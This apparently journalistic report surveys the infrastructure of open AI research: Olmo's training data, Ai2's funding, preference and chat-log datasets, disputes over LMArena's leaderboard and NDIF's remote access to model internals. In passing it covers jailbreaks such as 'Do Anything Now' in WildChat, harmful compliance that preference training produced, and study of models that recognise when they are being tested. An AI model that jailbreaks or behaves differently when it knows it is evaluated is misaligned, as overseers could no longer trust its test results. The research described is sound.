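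Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training had made Olmo more willing to fulfil harmful requests presented as fiction or as a hypothetical. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, traced part of this to individual training pairs in which the "better" reply complied and the "worse" one discouraged the request. It then changed the data and retrained the model to test the explanation. Its method also found a change that developers would be unlikely to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, on OLMo 2 7B, reports that removing the examples it had flagged significantly reduced harmful compliance.

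Such successes may be the exception. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to remove a range of habits that Olmo picks up in supervised fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the fine-tuning documents contained "valid" along with either "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing 10% of the documents, chosen by any of several methods, barely affected most of the habits. For most habits, no method did better than removing documents at random.

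O'Brien and colleagues guess that removing documents works for precise knowledge, such as how to alter a virus, because that knowledge comes from a small number of them. They guess that a general tendency can come from almost anywhere in the text, so the model may infer it from whatever remains. This explains the Goodfire result less well, though preference pairs that directly reward a behaviour are a more concentrated source of it than ordinary examples. Tice and colleagues did change a tendency, but mainly by adding text to the model's first stage of training, which may shape behaviour better than removing text later.

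### Public money, and a team that left

Releasing all this costs more than releasing weights, and Ai2 has had three large backers. Two of them fund its Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project, or OMAI. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded Ai2 $75 million for the project, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, added $77 million (Ai2, 2025). The money covers five years and also supports groups at four universities. The project's stated purpose is to build open models for scientific research in general, and research on AI itself is only one part of that. Nvidia presumably gains too, since more people training models would increase demand for its chips.

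The project's new B300 cluster started running in May 2026. Ai2 argued that an open project gets more out of each hour of computing than a closed one, because others can use the experiments as well as the final model. That is a good argument if exploratory work really makes up 82% of the effort. But OMAI's funding of $152 million over five years is small by industry standards, and is less than Google's average daily capital expenditure in 2025.

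By the time the cluster started, Ai2 had lost many of the people who might have used it. On 12 March 2026 it announced that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said. The board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of donated money.

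Within weeks Microsoft had hired Farhadi, Olmo co-lead Hanna Hajishirzi and two other senior figures, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. By May at least ten former Ai2 people had joined the company's Superintelligence team. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that they included the core of the Olmo effort. Ai2, which had about 200 staff, referred to "a small number of departures".

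Ai2's funding probably played a part, as well as salaries. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and was likely to prefer practical applications to building open models. The fund said its strategies were still under development. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so any cut would take effect only later.

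The work has continued so far. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, came back. Ai2 (2026) quotes Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, as saying that open models "remain fundamental to what we do". Olmicro, a suite of small models, appeared eight months after Farhadi left, but Ai2's collections on Hugging Face list no Olmo 4 among the releases since Olmo 3.1. Small models are cheaper and suit many of the researchers who asked Ai2 for them, but they don't narrow the gap with frontier models.

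### Are smaller open models good enough?

The main objection to relying on Olmo for alignment research is that it trails the most capable models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. Ai2 said only that the larger Olmo 3 was narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models of its size, such as Qwen3 32B. Ai2's flagship model is also now a year old.

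Some behaviours may not appear in a weaker model. In Pythia, after about 65,000 training steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text, while smaller ones largely did not. A researcher with only the small models would have missed this. Olmicro's average scores rise so regularly with size that a line through the four smaller models predicts the largest one's average to within 0.3 points, but a steadily rising average can hide an abrupt change in one behaviour.

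Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written from inside the Olmo project, argues that fully open models have to compete on performance and can't just copy what others did 6 to 12 months earlier. Krishnan, a researcher whose team used Olmo to study how models can unlearn facts, told Ai2 that such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like it. Researchers can't do them if the data is secret, and no one cares about the result if the model is too weak.

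Introspection is a good test of the objection because the first striking results came from a frontier lab. To test for it, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the ability strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested. It also found that training after the base stage made a large difference, but outsiders can't check which part of Claude's training was responsible.

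Ai2 publishes Olmo's training checkpoints and data, so researchers can test which stage of training produces an ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scored OLMo-3.1-32B by how often it correctly reported an inserted concept, minus how often it reported one that wasn't there, so a model that guesses scores 0. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the score was −11.5 percentage points, meaning more false alarms than correct reports. After direct preference optimization (DPO) it was +9.8. The study then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with only 5,000 of Ai2's public preference pairs and got +14.4 with β = 0.1, but about 0 with β = 0.5. Preference training can therefore produce this ability in an open model of moderate size, but only with suitable settings.

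This is good evidence about Olmo and a reasonable hypothesis about Claude. The effect in Olmo is modest, and a larger model might acquire the same ability in another way. A complete training history also doesn't make a behaviour easy to measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined Olmo 3 at four training stages for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Two versions of the paper's automated judge gave the same verdict on 86% to 91% of the base models' replies, but on only 37% to 47% of replies after later training. Even the agreement on base models was barely better than chance, because base models rarely show such signs and both versions mostly scored them zero.

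A weaker model with a known training history is still the better choice for questions about causes, because researchers can't answer them with a stronger model whose history is unknown. Only the companies can currently test whether the answers hold for frontier models, but they could easily let others help. The introspection study needed a checkpoint from before preference training and a few thousand preference pairs. A company could publish the same materials for a model it no longer sells without revealing its pretraining text, which carries most of the copyright risk.

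## Preference and conversation data: who can collect it

Ai2 had models write and judge the replies for most of Olmo's preference pairs, but answering many questions requires data from people. Human preference data records which of two or more answers a person considers better, and developers use it to train assistants. Conversation data consists of logs of people's exchanges with chatbots, which researchers use to study misuse and mistakes. Anyone with money or enough volunteers can collect preferences, but collecting logs requires a chatbot that many people want to use, and companies run nearly all of those.

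### How a reward model learns from a comparison

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from one of Anthropic's test sets. A user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other reply is a fluent account of the Electoral College, but it gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538 and the votes needed to win as 250 instead of 270. The record consists of the question, the two replies and a label for the better one, which here is the first because it is honest.

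A reward model is a language model that gives each reply a score r instead of writing text. The difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first reply:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

loss = −log P(reply the person chose)

Suppose the chosen reply scores 1 and the other 0. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen reply's score and lowering the other's. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score replies that nobody has rated. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to earn high scores.

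Anthropic's reward model scored the wrong answer about elections much higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model was prone to this error because it was trained only on replies written by models, while their researchers had written the wrong answer. The training data may also have rewarded polish over accuracy. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

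### Paid workers and volunteers

Anthropic had no public chatbot in 2022, so it had to pay people to talk to its models, as a university would. It hired them through the freelance websites Mechanical Turk and Upwork. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two replies and chose one. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. The paper describes about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

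When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained on the data therefore largely reflect the preferences of a few freelancers, most of them in the United States.

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the rest later. Bai and colleagues had benefited from other people's public data and hoped that such releases would become standard. In a section headed "Alignment Data as a Public Good", they say that researchers alone should not decide how AI systems behave, so they suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a very high-quality dataset.

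OpenAssistant, a project organised through the nonprofit LAION, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers over the internet. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The volunteers wrote almost all the messages, including the assistant's replies, and knew that the data would be public. The licence lets anyone use the data.

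Other volunteers ranked the replies to each message. The project combined conflicting rankings using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and gives priority to the largest majorities. The project also awarded points for good work and kept a "Trollboard" of contributors who drew many complaints.

Writing opening questions was popular with OpenAssistant's unpaid contributors, but writing good answers took research, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got beyond the first question. Only 10,968 were complete. A few enthusiasts also wrote a large share of the messages, so OpenAssistant had some of the same problem Anthropic had with its 20 workers.

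Human comparisons have since become less of a bottleneck. Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a model's in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and Ai2's preference pairs for Olmo show that a nonprofit can do something similar on a large scale. A model's judgements cost less than people's but reflect its habits, as the sycophancy in Olmo suggests. Models can't replace conversation logs, which are valuable only because real people wrote the questions.

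### Free chatbots in exchange for logs

Two research groups without a popular product collected data by offering people free access to other organisations' models. The first, led from the University of California, Berkeley, ran a website with 25 models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the site's first five months. To keep people visiting, the group built Chatbot Arena, a game in which people compare two anonymous models, and regularly published a ranking based on the results.

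The second group, at Cornell and Ai2, put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Neither required users to have an account. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the million or so conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024.

| Dataset | Makers | Size | Contributors | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Anthropic | About 162,000 comparisons | 143 people | Paid work |
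| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 161,443 messages | Over 13,500 people | Told that the data would be public |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Berkeley and others | 1,000,000 conversations | 210,479 IP addresses | Terms of use |
| WildChat | Cornell, Ai2 and others | 1,039,785 conversations | 204,736 IP addresses | Two separate agreements |

The projects differ in how clearly users knew what they were agreeing to. Visitors to the Berkeley site accepted terms of use that allowed the group to release their conversations. WildChat's users first agreed to a notice about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then had to confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it.

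Giving users free chatbot answers costs money. The Berkeley group ran its site on dozens of A100 GPUs, and the conversations in the dataset took several thousand GPU hours. The group's funders included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Samsung, and the Arena's sponsors included the venture capital firm a16z. WildChat had to buy its answers from OpenAI. Two programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the project, but its GPT-4 chatbot was still down from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

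Free access also attracts particular kinds of people. Zheng and colleagues say most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the group's own model and the site's default, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which uses the English part of the collection, treats the conversations as sessions in which people test the models. Insults in them may be experiments rather than signs of anger.

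WildChat is closer to ordinary use, though less so than its name suggests. About 30% of its users' IP addresses were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site with accounts. WildChat is therefore a poor guide to how common such requests are, but it gives safety researchers useful examples. It includes 2,337 uses of "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak, and the detectors flagged the chatbot's reply in about 16% of them.

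The public logs are also getting old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 WildChat conversations, all from before May 2024 and mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they can't show how people work with today's agents. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge, unexplained spikes in traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore uses only the conversations from before September 2024. That study mainly concerned Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Its researchers could not release the Copilot logs, so they repeated the analysis on WildChat, where outsiders could check it.

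Companies use the public collections too. For the chat versions of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Google must have far more conversations from its own products, but by using public prompts it avoids having to get private ones approved for research. Zheng and colleagues had expected this kind of reuse, since prompts stay useful after the models that first answered them are obsolete. Google's gifts to the Berkeley group thus helped its own researchers as well as others.

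### The Arena becomes a company

By spring 2025, Chatbot Arena had left the university and become a company, LMArena. BetaKit, a technology news site, reported that companies, academics and the public widely used its ranking. Visitors to the site still enter a prompt, read two anonymous replies and vote for one. LMArena then finds the scores that best predict the votes, using essentially the same formula as a reward model but on a different scale. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time.

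Each vote is also a preference record, with a new prompt that no developer had to pay for. A company that connects its model to the Arena through its own API can collect every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's service can request only 20% of the data from its model's contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million contests among 243 models to see who received the data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open models together received 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much as Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined. The latter four received less than 1% in total, although Berkeley had started the project.

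Part of the difference came from private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the one it chose to release. Entering more versions also brought in more prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 such versions between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

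Choosing the best of several scores overstates how good a model is, even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena argues more convincingly that the advantage fades as new votes arrive after a model's release. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger boosts, but those depend on how widely they assumed the versions would vary.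 Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

The paper and LMArena give similar figures for open models' share of the data. The paper gives 8.8% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena says that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests and accuses the paper of counting only the 8.8%. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. If so, the rules are the same for everyone, but a university with one model still gets little of the data the public contributes.

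The value of the data is less certain. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show that a model would climb the live ranking.

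Many of the paper's researchers, including its lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. LMArena also has an interest in the matter. It accepted some of the criticism and promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

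### Research on AI in use

If outsiders have few logs, their research may neglect problems that appear only when people use a product. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They divided credit for joint papers in proportion to the number of authors from each institution.

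They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to risks in use. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for authorship.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 |
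| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these subjects accounted for about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps in company research largely to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise the harm its product does. They also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future models.

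The counts are rough. For example, a paper on medical advice would not count as medical if its title and abstract never mentioned a hospital, clinician or health insurance. The small gap between 4% and 6% suggests that commercial incentives don't fully explain the neglect of these subjects, because universities neglected them almost as much. Either lack of data or academic fashion could explain the universities' neglect, and the study can't separate the two.

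Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records in tiers. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The records would include event logs, traces of how the system produced its output, and details of the model version, so that researchers could link a harmful reply to a particular model. Companies would get some protection from lawsuits in return, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

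### Counts instead of conversations

Companies have so far preferred to share statistics. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published data from its Economic Index, which shows how often people use Claude for various kinds of work. The index relies on Clio, a tool in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar summaries and, to protect privacy, leaves out groups that are too small. Strauss and colleagues complained that Clio covered only people who used Anthropic's app, not businesses that reached Claude through the API. Later editions of the index added API customers.

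Outsiders can use these percentages to study which jobs AI is changing, but not to check whether Claude answered well or to train a reward model or a dictionary. They also have to trust Anthropic's classification, because they can't read the conversations behind it.

Companies have good reasons not to release the conversations themselves. WildChat's users agreed to publication, whereas people who ask a commercial chatbot about an illness or a divorce generally have not. Removing names is not enough to protect them. Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, phone numbers and email addresses, and replaced each IP address with a code. They acknowledge that researchers could use the codes to link conversations by the same person, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used them to follow users over time. A message about a rare disease and another about a job in a small town might be harmless separately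 but identify somebody together. A company also can't take back a release once people have downloaded it.

Strauss and colleagues suggest using differential privacy for event logs. This technique adds enough random noise to the results that no one person's data noticeably changes them. It works well for counting how many people ask about medicine, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a chatbot encouraged a particular user's delusion, because that usually requires reading the conversation.

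Companies could instead ask users to donate conversations. This would cost much less than WildChat did, because the companies have already paid to run the model. But people would probably hold back the embarrassing or harmful conversations that safety researchers most need. WildChat collected many of those, probably because users didn't have to log in.

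## The National Deep Inference Fabric: a university service for studying large models

Outside researchers did most of the experiments described so far on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. One reason is memory. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at a useful speed means keeping all 405 billion parameters in GPU memory:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

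An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 11 of them. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the total to about 200 gigabytes, which fits on four H100s, but would slightly change the activations that the researcher wants to study. Splitting the model across many GPUs also means that experimental code has to handle activations that arrive in pieces.

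In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest model studied in each of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. In 2019 and 2020, the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The group blames the gap partly on engineering. But small models are also simpler to study and often come with dictionaries or checkpoints, so easier access to large ones would probably close only part of the gap.

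The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service led by Northeastern University in Boston. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines and lets researchers experiment on the models' internals over the internet.

### From text to internals

Access to a model comes in several levels, and each allows different research.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it can answer |
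|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | Does a certain jailbreak work? |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | Does rewording a question make a wrong answer slightly more likely? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | How much training does it take to remove the model's refusals? |
| Internals | Read and change activations while the model runs | Does the model represent a statement as false while asserting it? |
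| Weights | Copy the model and run it anywhere | All of these, for as long as the researcher keeps the files |

A model's text output omits much of the information researchers could use to study it. If a model always gives its most likely answer, it replies "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 51% or 99%. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 tries, but a researcher who can see the probabilities can measure it in one try. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model normally refuses to show, but it also changes the model. With access to the model's internals, a researcher can test a cause directly by altering one activation and observing the answer.

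David Bau, the Northeastern computer scientist who leads NDIF, wants to offer this level of access without handing over the weights. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) uses the term "structured access", from earlier work by Bucknall and Trager, for an arrangement in which the provider keeps the model and lets outsiders work on it through an interface with rules.

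### An experiment as a list of instructions

Researchers access the service through NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, the software in which most AI researchers write their programs. They write ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block, and NNsight records each operation in an "intervention graph" instead of running the code immediately.

The model's own computation is also a graph, in which operations take in values and produce new ones. Two kinds of arrow connect an intervention graph to it. A getter carries a value out of the model into one of the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a result back in. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't read layer 20 and write the result into layer 5 of the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

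NNsight then turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the parameters. When the experiment needs an activation, NDIF gathers the slices into one complete list of numbers, applies the researcher's operation and splits the result again. It sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving.

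Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example using Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher enters two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Left alone, the model continues the second with "Paris". The experiment has three steps:

1. At layer 5, read the activation at the last token of "Colosseum", a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Write it over the activation at the last token of "Louvre", and let the later layers run as usual.
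3. Save the model's output for the second prompt.

The model now answers "Rome", although the second prompt still mentions the Louvre. This technique is called activation patching, and it needs no dictionary. The result suggests that by layer 5 the model has stored something about the landmark at that position, and that later layers use it to find the city. It doesn't show which of the 4,096 numbers matter, or whether they represent the building or already represent the city. To find out where the information is stored, a researcher would repeat the test at other layers and other words.

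Researchers can run the same code on their own computers or on NDIF by changing one setting, so a student can develop a method on a small model and then run it on a large one. NNsight also supports training, so a researcher can fit a probe or a LoRA adapter on the server and download only the result.

Anthropic's Garcon, the internal tool that inspired TransformerLens, also lets researchers work on large models remotely. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garcon lets researchers run any code, which makes it unsafe for two people to share one copy of a model, so each needs their own. That is expensive even for a company. NDIF accepts only recorded graphs and applies them without permanently changing the model, so many people can use the same copy. Petals, a volunteer network, avoids the safety problem by having researchers run their code on their own computers, but the activations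 have to travel there and back. In tests, NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary requests, and NDIF was much faster at patching.

### Seconds saved and seconds lost

The group also compared NDIF with a four-H100 machine reserved for one researcher. The patching test used 32 sentences at a time.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model, own machine | 6.0 seconds | 43.6 seconds |
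| Loading the model, NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| One patching test, own machine | 0.33 seconds | 1.99 seconds |
| One patching test, NDIF | 1.00 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

NDIF's whole advantage comes from having loaded the model in advance. Each test takes longer on NDIF because the request has to cross the internet. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the researcher saves 42.9 seconds at the start and loses 0.38 seconds per test, so the private machine catches up after about 114 tests. Patching each of the model's 80 layers at ten different words takes 800 tests, and NDIF would finish about four minutes later than the private machine.

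Four minutes matters little to someone who doesn't have four H100s, but waiting for other users may be a bigger drawback. In a trial with up to 100 simulated users of the 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, the typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. The version tested handled requests one after another. The group planned to let several users share a single run of the model, but had not yet built this.

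### A four-year grant and 32 GPUs

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for NDIF through a $9 million grant to Northeastern, announced in 2024. The machines belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. A public interest technology network of 63 universities and colleges helps with training. Open Philanthropy and Manifund, which also support Neuronpedia, have funded several of the researchers.

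The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in HigherGov, a commercial database of government awards. NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025. If nobody renews the grant, the NNsight and NDIF code will still be public, but anyone taking over the service would need their own GPUs and staff, as with Neuronpedia.

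In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200s and six with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in all. It named four models:

| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

"Hot" presumably means loaded and ready, and "warm" that NDIF can load the model on request. The largest models have to take turns because they don't fit in memory together. Eight H200s hold about 1,130 gigabytes, but Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 and DeepSeek R1 needs at least 671, even at one byte per parameter. Two months earlier, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model and an image generator. Users can ask NDIF to load other models too, including training checkpoints.

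These models are large, but Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and the best open-weight models have improved a great deal since. NDIF has narrowed the gap in size more than in capability.

NDIF counted more than 110 published papers by June 2026 that used the service or NNsight, and its online chat group had over 1,200 members. The number of papers is a poor measure of demand for the shared machines, since researchers can also run NNsight on their own hardware. The service is free for research and teaching, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only people with an American affiliation or collaborator can use it. A group in Nairobi with no American partner can use the software but not the GPUs, which it probably needs more. People who don't program can run experiments through a website called Workbench.

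### Could companies open their models this way?

Bau compares NDIF to running an AI "with its head stuck in an MRI machine" in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. The service hosts only models whose makers have published the weights, so researchers cannot use it to study Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT.

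The software would also work on closed models, and Bau argues that companies should use it. Publishing weights is irreversible. When people used Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make sexual images of children, the company could not recall the copies it had released. Keeping models closed avoids this, but then only a few companies can look inside them for unexpected problems. Structured access would let outsiders examine a model while still letting the provider update it or cut off a user. A company could run the service itself or hand the model to a neutral host.

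The most obvious objection is theft, since a service that exposes internals might let someone piece together the weights. Bau's answer is to limit how much data users can download. Take a model with a trillion parameters, which at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, and suppose each account may download 10 megabytes a day:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per day = 200,000 account-days

A hundred conspirators would need five and a half years, and a provider should notice them long before that. Most experiments would fit within the limit. If each activation in this model has 16,000 numbers, a linear probe takes up about 32 kilobytes. But a dictionary with 131,000 latents would take up over 8 gigabytes, and downloading it within the limit would take more than two years. Researchers would have to leave it on the provider's machines and would lose it when their access ended.

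A neutral host would have to hold a copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second place to attack. A university computing centre may be less well defended than a frontier lab.

Download limits don't protect trade secrets nearly as well. Before NNsight sends anything to NDIF, it downloads a skeleton of the model, which contains no parameters but gives the shape of every part. This reveals nothing new about Llama, but for Claude or Gemini it would reveal the number of layers and the size of each activation. A company could disguise part of the skeleton, but researchers need to know that layer 5 exists in order to patch it, and they can measure the length of any activation they receive in full. Bau proposes trusted hosts and contracts, which can limit who learns these details but can't hide them from the researchers.

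Misuse is easier to deal with. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that seeing a model's internals could help people exploit its weaknesses. But each request arrives as a list of operations from a known account, so the provider can check it before running it, which isn't possible once people have the weights.

Companies would also face the cost of running such a service. Arjun Guha, who helps lead NDIF, told Northeastern University that experiments on a model's internals require running it very differently from how a commercial service does. Standard software for serving customers is fast partly because it handles many similar requests together, and it gives no access to activations. A company would have to set aside machines and engineers, and if its models run on Google's JAX instead of PyTorch, it would need to rebuild much of NNsight. Still, NDIF serves models of 405 and 671 billion parameters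 on about $2 million a year, so a frontier lab could afford a small service for approved researchers.

The weakest part of the proposal is the motive it gives AI companies to open their models. Bau suggests that businesses would invest more in products built on a model they could inspect and control. That may be true of some businesses, but AI companies have sold a great deal without offering such access. A company that exposed its model's internals would bear the risk to its secrets alone, while its rivals would learn from whatever researchers published.

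### Free chatbots for scientists

Companies have given academics more since Bau wrote, but mostly finished products. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its best models through 2027. More than 13,000 people applied in the first wave, requesting up to 65,000 seats in total, and OpenAI held a lottery for the first 10,000 (OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026)).

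On 16 November the company raised the target to 200,000 and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, each grant covers a researcher and up to two collaborators. The new grants provide ChatGPT Plus, the ordinary $20-a-month subscription, for up to a year. If every seat were taken for the full year, the subscriptions would be worth $36 million at that price, four times NDIF's whole grant. They cost OpenAI less than that to provide.

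This is black-box use. A biologist can ask ChatGPT to analyse a genome, and an alignment researcher can have it write code for an experiment on Llama, but neither can see what happens inside ChatGPT. OpenAI, however, reserves the right in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* to study how participants use the product, although it does not train models on their data by default.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have schemes for people who study AI safety. These provide credit for the API.

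| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Responsible deployment, reducing risks, effects on society | High-priority safety and alignment topics |
| Usual credit | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | $1,000 |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Standard ones |
| Applications reviewed | Every three months | Every month |
| Internals | No | No |

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* also excludes fine-tuning, which Anthropic offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's separate credits for academic scientists likewise cover only standard models. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of partners who test them before release, and does not specify whether those partners can see the models' internals.

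Companies restrict even research that uses only a model's outputs. Anyone who tests jailbreaks with Anthropic's free credit is bound by its usage policy and may trigger enforcement. Anthropic can exempt close collaborators of its staff, and it sends other jailbreak researchers to its bug bounty programme. Researchers in OpenAI's scheme must also follow the usual rules, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells those who lose their accounts to appeal. Critics of a company therefore depend on its permission, and Anthropic can let a close collaborator of its staff do work that an equally qualified researcher without that connection cannot.

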